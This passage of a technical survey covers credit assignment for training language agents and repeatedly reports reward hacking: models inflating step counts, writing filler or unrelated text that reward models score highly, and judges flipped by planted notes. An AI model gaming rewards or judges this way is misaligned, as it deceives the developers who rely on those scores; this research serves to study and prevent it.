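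The inverse weights are exact only under certain sampling conditions, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a real tree doesn't meet them because it mixes ordinary and selected continuations. With a 3-billion-parameter model, TreeHCA answered 44.9% of questions exactly right across seven question sets, compared with a published 44.3% for HCAPO. Replacing its credit rule with one from another tree method lowered the score on one set from 51.8% to 49.6%. This is weak evidence for the inverse weights, because each version was trained only once and TreeHCA's results on that set varied by 2.3 points between runs.

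### How much the step raised the probability of the right answer

A trainer can also score the answer instead of the step. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), which Guoqing Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this after every turn. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), the trainer calculates the model's probability of the right answer given everything so far, averaged per token, and rewards the turn with the change in that probability since the previous turn. The last turn gets the outcome reward instead.

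This works well for the lookup. If the model's probability of the right birthplace equals the agent's chance of success, L raises it from 0.4 to 0.9 and gets a score of 0.5, while skipping L gets 0. The difference between the two scores equals the difference in the chance of success.

The note is more interesting. Suppose that after a lookup N commits the agent to a birthplace, and that the agent draws this birthplace from its own beliefs, so it names the right one 90% of the time. The probability of the right answer then goes from 0.9 to 1 if the note is right, and from 0.9 to 0 if it is wrong. The average gain is

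0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

So the note's average score is 0, which is correct, because without it the agent would have chosen between the same answers with the same probabilities a moment later. But if the trainer changes losses to 0, the note's average score rises to 0.09. With the drift equation from the previous section and a learning rate of 1, the share of trajectories containing the note then grows from 10% to 90% in about 296 updates.

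Without a lookup, the agent names the right birthplace only 40% of the time, but the note's average score is higher, at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is enough for the same spread in about 111 updates. In general, a note that commits to an answer scores p(1 − p) on average, where p is the agent's chance of being right. This is largest when p is one half, so a score that ignores losses rewards commitment most when the agent is least sure.

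HCAPO's squared credit has a similar flaw. If a note written after a lookup names the right birthplace, success becomes certain and the exact ratio is 1/0.9. If it names a wrong one, the run fails and the credit is 0. The average credit is therefore 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1, while a note that names no birthplace earns 0.9. Answering immediately also earns 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the note to an answer, but it does have a reason to commit to a birthplace rather than take another step that leaves the question open, such as one more check.

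The zero average also depends on the model's probability matching the agent's real chance of success. Many agents reason before they answer. If the trainer measures the probability of the right answer before that reasoning, it may be only 0.6, even though the agent will eventually be right 90% of the time. A note that states the conclusion early then earns 0.3 on average, with all losses counted, without changing the chance of success. In the previous section's terms, the model's probability is a potential that does not return to 0 at the end, so no later step cancels the 0.3.

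*CIGPO* (2026), a variant for agents that read evidence over several turns, calculates the gain with a frozen reference model, so training can't change the evaluator. But the agent improves during training and may learn facts that the frozen model lacks. If the frozen model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.6 and then treats the note as reliable, the note again earns 0.3 for stating what the agent had already learned.

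*CIGPO*, however, uses log-probabilities, which heavily penalize confident mistakes. If the frozen model gives 99% to the place named in the note, and 1% to the right place when the note is wrong, the average gain falls to about 0.04. With log-probabilities from the agent's own model, where the starting probability is 0.9, the average gain is about −0.36, so the agent loses credit for the note. This protection disappears if the trainer discards or shrinks negative gains.

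### A baseline of random documents

A turn's gain mixes the effects of the agent's reasoning, its search query and the documents returned. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the effect of the search. They calculate the log-probability of the right answer with the documents that the search returned, then recalculate it after replacing those documents, and the agent's summary of them, with ones from other questions. The score is the difference between the log-probability with the real documents and the average over three such replacements. Earlier notes stay the same in both versions, so their presence alone can't raise the score.

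The score's benefit depends on what the real documents are compared with. On average over seven sets of questions, the agents answered 40.3% exactly right without the score and 43.0% with it. When Liang and colleagues compared the real documents with an empty space instead, the result was again 40.3%. They attribute this to length, because a context with documents differs from an empty one in more than its information. Using the lowest-ranked results for the same query as the comparison gave 41.4%.

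A high probability gain does not always mean that the agent used what the tool returned ("Tool calls that agents make but do not use" covers gains that remain after an image is swapped). A useful search can also have a negative gain. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about when builders completed the Eiffel Tower. The search found the right passage, but the passage mentioned both 1887 and 1889, and the model, which already knew the answer, became slightly less sure of 1889. Liang and colleagues therefore set scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0.

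Two other safeguards show how quickly agents adapt to such a score. IG-Search gives the bonus only to the tokens of the search query and divides it by the query's length. Without the division, agents wrote needlessly long queries to collect more of the bonus, and accuracy fell to 40.8%. When negative scores counted in full, agents searched less and less to avoid the penalty, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, below the result with no score. Liang and colleagues settled on multiplying negative scores by 0.1, which worked better than removing them entirely.

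The published methods therefore treat losses very differently:

| Method | What the likelihood measures | What happens to negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | fit of the step with the outcome, relative to the trajectory's average | changed to 0 in successful trajectories |
| RELACE (Chakrabarti and Indurthi) | the step's score with the outcome, divided by its score without it | changed to 0 in successful trajectories |
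| TreeHCA (Mukherjee and colleagues) | change in the answer's log-probability, used for exploring and weighting | credit comes from checked outcomes, and failures count |
| IGPO, as restated in *A²TGPO* | change in the answer's probability | enter the reward like gains |
| *CIGPO* | change in the answer's log-probability under a frozen model | enter the reward like gains |
| IG-Search (Liang and colleagues) | the answer's log-probability with real documents, minus that with random ones | changed to 0 if smaller than 0.5, otherwise multiplied by 0.1 |

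IG-Search's treatment of losses would be dangerous for notes, because it would encourage a note written without evidence and discourage the same note when there is evidence for it. Suppose a note commits to a birthplace without a lookup, and the model then gives that place a probability of 99%, leaving 1% for the right place if the note is wrong. The note's average score is −1.85 if losses count in full, but +0.14 under IG-Search's rules. After a lookup, the gain from a right note is so small that the trainer ignores it under those rules, and the rare wrong notes bring the average to about −0.05.

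IG-Search avoids this by giving the bonus only to queries, and its agents' behaviour suggests that the restriction works. They averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, the method IG-Search builds on. On questions that need several facts, they averaged 2.4, compared with 2.3. So the agents mostly dropped searches they didn't need. Extending the bonus to all of the agent's text lowered accuracy to 41.3%.

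But IG-Search also keeps a reward from AutoRefine, given to the whole trajectory, that depends on whether the agent's summaries of the documents contain the right answer. If a summary names a birthplace from memory, the trajectory gets this reward when the guess is right, and when the guess is wrong the reward is no lower than if the summary had named no place.

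## Credit from a judge that reads the steps

A likelihood score measures how the note N changes the probability of an answer. Because a judge reads the note, it could detect that the lookup had already returned everything the note contains. This makes judges attractive for step credit, but it also lets an agent earn credit through wording.

### What the marks measure

Some judges are general language models with a prompt that describes a good step. Others are process reward models (PRMs), which developers train specifically to score the steps of a solution. That training needs a label for each step. Human annotators supplied about 800,000 labels for PRM800K, the most widely used set, and these cover only 12,000 maths problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM*. Some developers instead have a model finish the solution many times from each step and use its success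 rate as the label.

One kind of label measures the success rate, and the other measures correctness. After a lookup, a perfect model of the success rate would give 0.9 both before and after the note N, so N would add nothing. A perfect model of correctness would give N the highest score. How the trainer turns that score into credit determines whether a decorative step is rewarded.

### A critic that knows the answer

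Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a prompted judge to train search agents. After each attempt, a language model that training doesn't change, called the critic, receives the question, the whole trajectory and the right answer. It marks a search Good if it led towards useful information and Bad if it produced misleading or redundant evidence. The judge used by Jung and colleagues only picked segments to test, but here the marks become part of the credit:

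credit of a turn = α × (1 if Good, 0 if Bad) / (number of Good turns) + (1 − α) × GRPO credit

Knowing the answer makes the critic's job easier. It may be hard to tell during the search whether a page about the founder's family is useful, but afterwards the critic can check whether it contains the birthplace. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with a critic no larger than itself answered 34.3% of questions exactly right across four question sets, compared with 29.6% for the best competing method. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 38.4% and 36.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 updates, while adding the critic's marks let the agent keep improving.

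The critic is supposed to mark redundant turns Bad, which should catch steps like N, but a Bad mark carries no penalty. Suppose the critic scores the note N as its own turn, α is 0.5, and the final answer gets no mark. If the critic correctly marks N Bad 90% of the time, N gets 0 in those cases. In the other 10%, N splits the credit with the lookup and gets 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. N therefore averages 0.025, compared with 0 for leaving it out, so with a learning rate of 1 it goes from 10% to 90% of trajectories in about 1,060 updates. If a Bad mark subtracted as much as a Good mark adds, N would average −0.2 and die out.

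### Rules that see only what changed

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, take nearly the opposite approach and hide the outcome from the evaluator. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each environment, five of each kind:

- Evidence rules check whether a step revealed something relevant to the task.
- Execution rules check whether it completed an operation that the task needs.
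- Invalidity rules check whether the action was malformed, rejected or a repeat that changed nothing.

A program fills in the details of each task, such as the person and the fact that a question asks about. It then applies the rules to each step's action, the situation before it, and what the environment returned. No language model judges the steps during training, and the rules don't use the right answer, the outcome or any later step.

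This is useful when an agent rarely succeeds. In early training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success, so GRPO had little to compare.

TRCA combines two rewards. The first applies whenever a step satisfies an evidence or execution rule, and includes a penalty for invalid actions. The second applies only the first time the agent satisfies a given rule. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so satisfying a rule again gives a fifth of the original reward. A note in which the agent merely claims confirmation changes nothing in the environment and should receive no reward. It could perhaps satisfy an execution rule about extracting supporting evidence, but repeating it would give much less reward.

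On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 83.8% of the time with TRCA and 75.0% with GRPO. The gains in question answering were smaller. TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one, 1.9 and 1.1 points above HCAPO in the same comparison. Tan and colleagues themselves reported 48.3% for HCAPO with the larger model, only 0.1 points below TRCA. Still, an evaluator that isn't given the outcome did at least as well on these tasks as a score that depends on it. Of the two rewards, the first-time reward contributed more, but using it alone lowered the smaller agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

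### When correct steps add up

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its marks to train maths models. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is the sum of its own mark and all later marks. In one failed attempt they describe, the first three steps are thinking and the other six are the solution. The thinking steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step gets negative credit. Stopping after the thinking would have raised the total from 2.54 to 2.71.

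The models learned to think without solving the problem. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of the steps' marks with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's mark as its credit, and later steps get 0. Suppose the museum agent's lookup and answer each get a mark of 0.9, and its note gets 0.95. If the marks are summed, writing the note raises the credit at that point from 0.9 to 1.85. The minimum is 0.9 with or without the note, so writing it earns no extra credit.

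In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version. They multiply each mark by a weight that is larger for lower marks, then add the results. The weights in a trajectory sum to one, so the note takes some weight away from the lookup. With their settings, the credit from the note onward rises from 0.45 to 0.57. The incentive remains, at about an eighth of its size under the sum.

The minimum made training much more stable. A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 49.3% when trained with the PRM alone and 48.3% when trained on checked answers. The runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the PRM average to 53.3%, but most of this gain came from one test, AMC23. On the other four tests, the combined method averaged about 46%, compared with 45% for each of the other two methods.

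Without any checked answers, reward hacking returned at around update 270. The models wrote irrelevant text such as "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all, and the PRM scored it highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. The minimum doesn't help, because a response without a solution has no low-scoring solution step. The version with some checked answers stayed stable.

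### How the formula shapes the exploit

Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) that marks each step correct or incorrect and then judges the whole solution. They tried several formulas for computing a reward from this output, and the exploits result from these formulas.

One formula was 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict. If one of five steps is wrong, the first term is 0.32. Splitting the four correct steps into nineteen raises it to 0.38 without fixing the mistake. The models learned to inflate their step counts. One problem took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

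Another formula gave each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps. The trainer subtracted the average step reward from each step's reward, rescaled the results and scored each step by adding them up from that step onward. If the average is 0.15, then before rescaling, a correct one-step solution gets 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, while the first step of a correct ten-step solution gets 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. The models put whole solutions into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average per step.

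Using only the verdict avoids both problems, but that reward doesn't require the verdict to be about the question asked. The models attempted the problem, then added an unrelated one they could solve. The PRM approved the added solution and gave the full reward of 1, while accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. Training with their best PRM, which explains each mark before giving it, then produced a model that averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked answers. So a judge can be a very good source of reward when the required format makes it harder to exploit.

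A fourth method gave each step the whole solution's credit, but only if the step's mark agreed with it. Correct steps therefore gained from successes but lost nothing from failures. After a lookup, the museum agent's note is always correct, so it would get 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 on average. Answering directly would get 0.25, because a wrong answer would still get −0.65. Step counts grew under this method too, unless the trainer penalized extra steps. Rahman and colleagues blame the PRM's difficulty in finding mistakes in long solutions, but the one-sided credit would favour extra correct steps even if the PRM were perfect.

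### Empty steps and impressive ones

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, observed something very close to N in small models that answer questions from a supplied text. Training on outcomes alone made the answers more faithful to the text but the reasoning less faithful. So when the final answer was right, they gave each sentence of reasoning +1 if a checking model found it faithful and −1 otherwise. The models learned to write correct sentences that added no information.

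Nie and colleagues added a penalty for repeating the meaning of earlier sentences. For each faithful sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the penalty is 0.2 the first time that earlier sentence is restated, 0.4 the second time, and so on, but the reward can't fall below 0. A first restatement therefore still gets 0.8. The penalty depends only on similarity, so it wouldn't apply to a true but irrelevant remark in new words.

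Its measured effect was modest. Removing it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%, and the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a cruder penalty for repeated phrases lowered accuracy much more, to 54.7%.

Other models learn to sound convincing. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition maths with a PRM's score as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, they had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or about 43%.

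The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, but it doesn't reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. With a second PRM, which looks for the first wrong step, the model learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. This earned a perfect score without solving any problems. These tests are harsh because the model was too small to raise its score much by solving the problems.

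Wording can also mislead judges that evaluate agents. *Gaming the Judge* reports that changing only an agent's written reasoning can raise judges' false positives by up to 90%.

### Does knowing the outcome bias the judge?

CriticSearch's critic sees how every attempt ended, and people who know an outcome often judge earlier decisions unfairly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes two such effects. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. Hindsight bias is believing, once the outcome is known, that it was more likely all along.

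The museum agent's lookup is a good decision even in the one case in ten when the final answer is wrong, but a judge with outcome bias would mark it Bad then. If the judge marked every step Good after a success and Bad after a failure, it would be giving uniform credit again, which is noisy but doesn't favour the note.

The note benefits if the outcome affects some marks more than others. The right answer can leak into the marks, as it can into HCAPO's scores. A judge that has the answer may credit a note for naming the same birthplace, but a search query written beforehand usually can't name it.

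*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related bias, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for hindsight bias, which checks whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value after the model is given that value. The test does not cover how models judge the quality of an agent's earlier steps.

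Rahman and colleagues offer evidence closer to step credit. They trained one PRM on labels from a verifier that saw the correct answer, and another on the majority vote of 16 readings by a verifier that didn't. On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the PRM trained on labels made with the answer scored 66.4 and the other scored 67.5 (out of 100, combining accuracy on correct and flawed solutions). They say the verifier anchored on the answer it was shown, approving flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong.

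The scores don't establish this, because the two PRMs differ in more than access to the answer. Labels from a single reading without the answer gave a score of 63.9. If the verifier with the answer also read each solution once, seeing the answer helped overall, even if it introduced some bias. A cleaner test would follow the experiments on people, which hold the decision fixed and vary only the outcome. The judge would mark the same lookup, with the same page returned, once in a run that ends in a right answer and once in a run that ends in a wrong one.

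Studies of other misleading cues make outcome bias plausible. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 texts. In one condition, they labelled each text as a revision and presented a random low score as its earlier grade. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average, by up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the label nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect.

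But unlike a random score, which contains no information about the text, the outcome contains some information about the steps, so a judge should change its view of a lookup somewhat on learning that the answer was wrong. It's only a bias if the judge changes its view too much.

### Limiting the judge to observable evidence

One way to address these problems is to show the judge only what the agent did and what the environment returned, as TRCA's rules do. This removes outcome bias completely, because the rules don't take the outcome as input. It also removes most of the reward for persuasion, because an agent's claim that "the evidence confirms this" doesn't change what a search returned.

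A judge can still be misled by claims when it has access to the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check an agent's work. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.

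The museum agent's note would probably have less influence than the expert's. When Brown and colleagues placed their note in the middle of the trajectory, as if the agent had written it, its effect fell by about half. On four of the five task sets, false claims of success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure. But even a small credit error is enough to spread the note.

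Hiding the agent's text can leave useful reasoning without credit. Working out which of two founders the question means may be the most valuable step in a trajectory, but it changes nothing that TRCA's rules check. The rules also reward finding relevant evidence even if the agent never uses it. Methods such as FaithEyes directly address whether evidence is used (see "Rewarding steps for being used"). "Do the scores find the steps that mattered?" covers how well judges' marks agree with replay.

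## Credit from removing or replaying a step

A judge can only estimate how the museum agent would have done without its note, but a trainer can find out by returning to the point before the note, having the agent do something else, and checking its answer. Because these reruns take a lot of computation, some methods instead mask the step in the finished text and recalculate the probability of the answer, and others predict the result of an alternative without carrying it out. These shortcuts make it easier for a decorative step to earn credit.

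### Masking a step in the finished text

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) used masking to train small models on school maths problems. A program picks up to ten spans in each solution, such as a calculation or a sentence. It replaces one span at a time with filler tokens of the same length, and the trainer measures how far the log-probability of the model's final answer drops. The span with the largest drop gets a weight of 4, the span with the smallest gets 0.5, and the others fall in between. The trainer then multiplies each token's credit, which would otherwise be uniform, by the weight of its span.

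Weighting credit by these drops raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points on three models, but only one gain was statistically significant at the end of training. When Khandoga and colleagues reversed the weights, all three models did worse than with uniform credit, so the drops contain useful information. The method didn't help with writing code. They suggest this is because correct code depends on many parts at once, while a maths answer often depends on one or two calculations.

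Masking a step can understate its contribution because everything after the step stays in place. If the note N names the birthplace, masking the page that the lookup L returned barely lowers the probability of the answer, because the model can copy the answer from the note. Masking the note barely lowers it either, because the page is still there. Both steps look dispensable, even though the information came from the lookup. The largest drop always gets a weight of 4, however small it is, so a slight difference decides which step gets the most credit.

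Suppose the note ranks first. After a lookup, its average uniform credit is 0.25, so its tokens get 4 × 0.25 = 1. The method gives answer tokens a fixed weight of 1.5, so answering immediately gets 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The note's credit error is therefore 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. This error shrinks as the agent learns to make the lookup every time, because the group average rises towards 0.9, but by then the agent may already write the note out of habit.

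In one solution in the paper, masking the central fraction calculation gives a score of 806, which makes sense. Masking an opening phrase about breaking the problem down step by step gives 387, while masking the final subtraction gives only 102. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the model has the earlier total. The opening phrase's high score is harder to explain. The model may have come to rely on such phrases, or the filler tokens used for masking may disrupt its predictions because they did not appear in the middle of a text during pretraining. Longer spans also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56), which would favour a long note over a short one.

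### Predicting the result of an alternative

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues compared actions with their alternatives in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018). Their method, COMA, is for teams of agents that share one reward. A critic, which is a model that predicts the reward, estimates the value Q of the action that one agent took. The trainer subtracts the average predicted value of all the actions that this agent could have taken, weighted by their probabilities, while keeping the other agents' actions fixed:

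credit = Q(h, a) − Σ π(a′ | h) · Q(h, a′)

If the predicted values are accurate, this is the action's advantage. The average is the same whichever action the agent took, so it is a history term and creates no incentive. But if the critic overrates situations with a note by 0.05, the note has a credit error of 0.05.

Success also depends on luck, such as whether the museum's website is working. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) use information from later in the run to separate luck from skill. The trainer compares the actual outcome with the outcome expected given that information, so bad luck counts less against a good step. To avoid bias, Mesnard and colleagues require that this information contain nothing about the agent's actions.

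A server log that shows an outage would satisfy this rule, but the fact that the birthplace appeared in the agent's context would not, because it reveals that the agent made the lookup. A trainer who used that fact would compare trajectories with a lookup against an expected success rate of 0.9, and those without one against 0.4. Credit would average 0 in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to make the lookup.

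COCOA (Meulemans and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in the hindsight ratio of Harutyunyan and colleagues. It credits an action with that ratio minus 1, which is 0.38 for L and 0 for N. It defines the outcome by the reward itself, or by a learned description of what earned it, rather than by the state in which the agent received it. For a language agent, that state might be the whole transcript, which shows every step the agent took. Each step would then have a hindsight probability of 1, and the credit would be as noisy as giving every step the whole reward.

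A trainer can also learn a model of the environment and use it to predict the alternative run. The model in *Look Back* (2026) predicts what another action would have led to, given what happened in the real run. In the paper's experiments, training with these predictions worked as well as training with true counterfactual results, and used one real interaction instead of four. The experiments also tested CCA, apparently the method of Mesnard and colleagues. Its results varied widely between runs, possibly because it is difficult to learn the task while keeping the hindsight information independent of the actions.

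Like the critic, a learned environment model creates an incentive wherever its errors differ between options. The only way to check its prediction about an alternative is to run that alternative.

### Running the alternative

Meng and colleagues, whose proof about history terms came up earlier, combine predictions with real reruns. Their method, PCCC-RL, trains agents that search, read and verify passages before answering a question. The final reward is 1 only if the answer is right and the agent lists the right supporting passages. The method works as follows:

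1. The agent makes eight attempts at each question. Before each decision, the system saves the complete state, including the tools' state, counters and random-number generators.
2. A small model predicts the credit d of every decision.
3. The trainer picks some decisions at random for replay and records the probability q of picking each one. This probability is higher where the prediction is likely to be far off and the replay is cheap, and never below 5%.
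4. For each decision it picked, the trainer samples an alternative from a frozen model that has access only to the history before the decision, and not to the step the agent took.
5. The system restores the saved state twice. A frozen copy of the agent continues to the end once from the original step and once from the alternative. The difference between the two final rewards is D.
6. A decision without a replay gets the predicted credit d. A decision with a replay gets d + (D − d)/q.

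The division by q is what makes the prediction's errors cancel. Suppose the small model likes notes and predicts a credit of 0.1 for N, when the true difference is 0. If the trainer replays the note one time in five, N gets 0.1 in the other four. In the replays it gets 0.1 + (0 − 0.1)/0.2 = −0.4 on average. The overall average is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0

So influencing the predictor doesn't increase the note's credit. But the update is noisier, because the rarest replays count twenty times. In one diagnostic test, the 1% of decisions with the largest weights carried about 26% of the total weight in the update.

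### Why the alternative must not depend on the step

Suppose the trainer scores each step by comparing it with a paraphrase of itself. The lookup and a reworded lookup both give a 0.9 chance of success, so the lookup earns 0. Skipping the lookup also earns 0, because two ways of skipping it both give a 0.4 chance. Both comparisons are accurate, but the agent learns nothing about whether to make the lookup. Meng and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example, in which one action always succeeds, the other always fails, and the trainer compares each with itself.

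In the earlier equation, the value of the alternative is part of b, and therefore harmless, if it depends only on the history. If it also depends on the step, it becomes part of the credit error e. For example, the trainer might compare the note with a corrupted note that names the wrong town, but compare an immediate answer with a paraphrase of that answer. The agent succeeds only 60% of the time after the corrupted note, so the note would earn 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, while the immediate answer would earn 0. The 0.3 measures how much better a true note is than a misleading one, but the agent was choosing whether to write a note at all. With these credits and a learning rate of 1, the note would go from 10% to 90% of trajectories in about 89 updates.

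The first version of Meng (2026), *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, had this weakness. It describes a different algorithm, CVT-RL, which replaces steps with altered versions of themselves, such as paraphrases, and its results don't apply to PCCC-RL. When Meng and colleagues gave PCCC-RL alternatives that depended on the step, its score on one set of questions fell from 36.8% to 35.3%. This is evidence that such alternatives make training worse, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to write decorative steps.

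Deleting a step is safe by this standard if the trainer compares every option at that point with the same empty step. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents work in teams and exchange messages, deleting a message gives later agents an input they would normally never receive, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more reruns. But this bias is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it too is a history term. It distorts comparisons between steps at different points but doesn't affect the choice between writing the note and leaving it out.

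### How much the replays helped

With PCCC-RL, a 7-billion-parameter agent got both the answer and the supporting passages right on 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages. These scores are 4.19 and 3.86 points higher than those of a baseline that had the same access to replays and trained the same kind of predictor on them, but didn't apply the correction in step 6. PCCC-RL did better in all eight paired runs on each set, so the correction seems to help beyond the extra information that replays provide.

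In a stricter test, both methods used identical records and made a single update each. Their scores differed by 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the uncorrected predictor having small credit errors that only matter after many updates, but the test is too noisy to rule out other explanations.

The agents also became better at noticing missing evidence. One test question was about the birthplace of a museum's founder. When Meng and colleagues removed the passage that named the town, the baseline agent still gave the old answer, while the PCCC-RL agent replied that the evidence didn't include the birthplace. Across 300 questions with a passage removed, the PCCC-RL agents responded correctly 74.8% of the time and the baseline agents 68.7%.

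Because it replays steps, PCCC-RL needs about twice as much computation as training on outcomes alone for the same number of ordinary attempts. The main comparison partly accounts for this by giving every method the same total number of generated tokens, including replays. Choosing carefully which steps to replay didn't always improve results. At the largest computing budget on MuSiQue, replaying decisions without this targeting scored 39.5%, compared with 36.8% for PCCC-RL, although both results varied by more than three points between runs.

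### More alternatives, or the same luck

A single pair of runs with independent luck gives a very noisy measurement. After a lookup, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without the note N. In 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), one run succeeds and the other fails by luck, so N gets +1 or −1. The average credit for this decorative step is 0, but its average squared credit is 0.18, higher than the 0.1525 it has under uniform credit, which uses no replay.

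More runs reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues' method, C3, samples several alternatives at a decision, continues each to the end, and compares each one's average reward with that of the others. With four alternatives and four runs of each, their noise formula gives 0.03 for the museum note. In a team of two agents, credit from four runs per alternative had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 runs. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference, so running the alternatives was far more accurate than predicting their results.

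C3 also works well for training. It beat the stronger of two other methods for training agent teams by 8.28 points on a maths test. When Meng and colleagues adapted it to single agents, it scored within a point of PCCC-RL on all three of their question sets, and slightly above it on one.

Another way to reduce the noise is to use the same random numbers in both runs. A language model picks each token using its probabilities and some random numbers. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) assigns these random numbers by turn, line and position. Its method, TWICE, therefore uses the same random numbers in both runs at every later turn, even if the changed turn was longer or shorter. If the note doesn't influence what the agent does next, both runs produce the same answer and N gets exactly 0.

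The luck in paired runs doesn't match perfectly in practice, but matching it helps a lot. Surio and colleagues estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions by running each 128 times. TWICE gave the wrong sign to 6.9% of the decisions that mattered, compared with 21.7% for a similar method with independent luck. These percentages leave out decisions with an advantage below 0.05, which would include a decorative note. But paired runs had the most similar outcomes for those decisions, with a correlation of 0.72, so TWICE should be least noisy there. ("Do the scores find the steps that mattered?" covers replay as a check on other kinds of score.)

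TWICE also produced more accurate agents. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with it answered an average of 42.7% of questions exactly right across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for the method with independent randomness and 37.4% for GRPO. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but doubling GRPO's attempts raised its average only to 38.1%.

### What the note and a repeated lookup earn

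With accurate replay and a sound final reward, the museum agent has no incentive to write the note. N's average credit is 0 whether or not a lookup came before it, however convincing the note is. A likelihood score or a judge must evaluate the note's text correctly to reach this result, while replay doesn't evaluate the text at all.

But zero credit does not penalize the note, so if the agent already writes it in most trajectories when training starts, accurate credit gives it no reason to stop. Meng and colleagues found something similar with unsupported claims on MuSiQue. Replay credit alone reduced these from 17.3% to 14.1% of all claims, an explicit penalty alone reduced them to 9.6%, and the two together to 6.3%. Replay works better when the final reward itself deducts points for the unwanted step. Surio and colleagues tested their replay method, TWICE, with a reward that deducts 0.05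 points per search. On HotpotQA, TWICE raised the score after the deduction from 34.9 to 44.3 and reduced searches from 2.41 to 1.92, because alternative runs that answered earlier exposed unnecessary searches. If the reward included a small deduction for notes, replay would give N negative credit, since N has no benefit to offset the deduction.

Replay can also give zero credit to steps that look essential. Suppose the museum agent makes the same lookup twice. If the trainer removes either one, the other still finds the birthplace and the chance of success stays at 0.9. Each lookup therefore earns 0, even though removing both would lower the chance to 0.4.

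The first lookup scores zero only if the agent reliably makes the second one in the rerun. If it did so half the time, removing the first would lower the chance of success by 0.25, to 0.65, and the first lookup would score 0.25. The two zeros therefore don't mislead training, because each lookup is dispensable as long as the agent can be counted on to make the other. But they are plainly wrong as a measure of what the lookups contributed together, and Shapley division is an attempt to measure that better.

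PCCC-RL improved less over the baseline on questions with more than one route to the evidence, where the agent can recover from a missed passage. The gain on these questions was 2.8 points on HotpotQA and 1.7 on MuSiQue, compared with 5.1 and 4.4 on questions with only one route. This is probably because replaying one step at a time gives a step less credit when another can take its place, although the questions may also differ in other ways.

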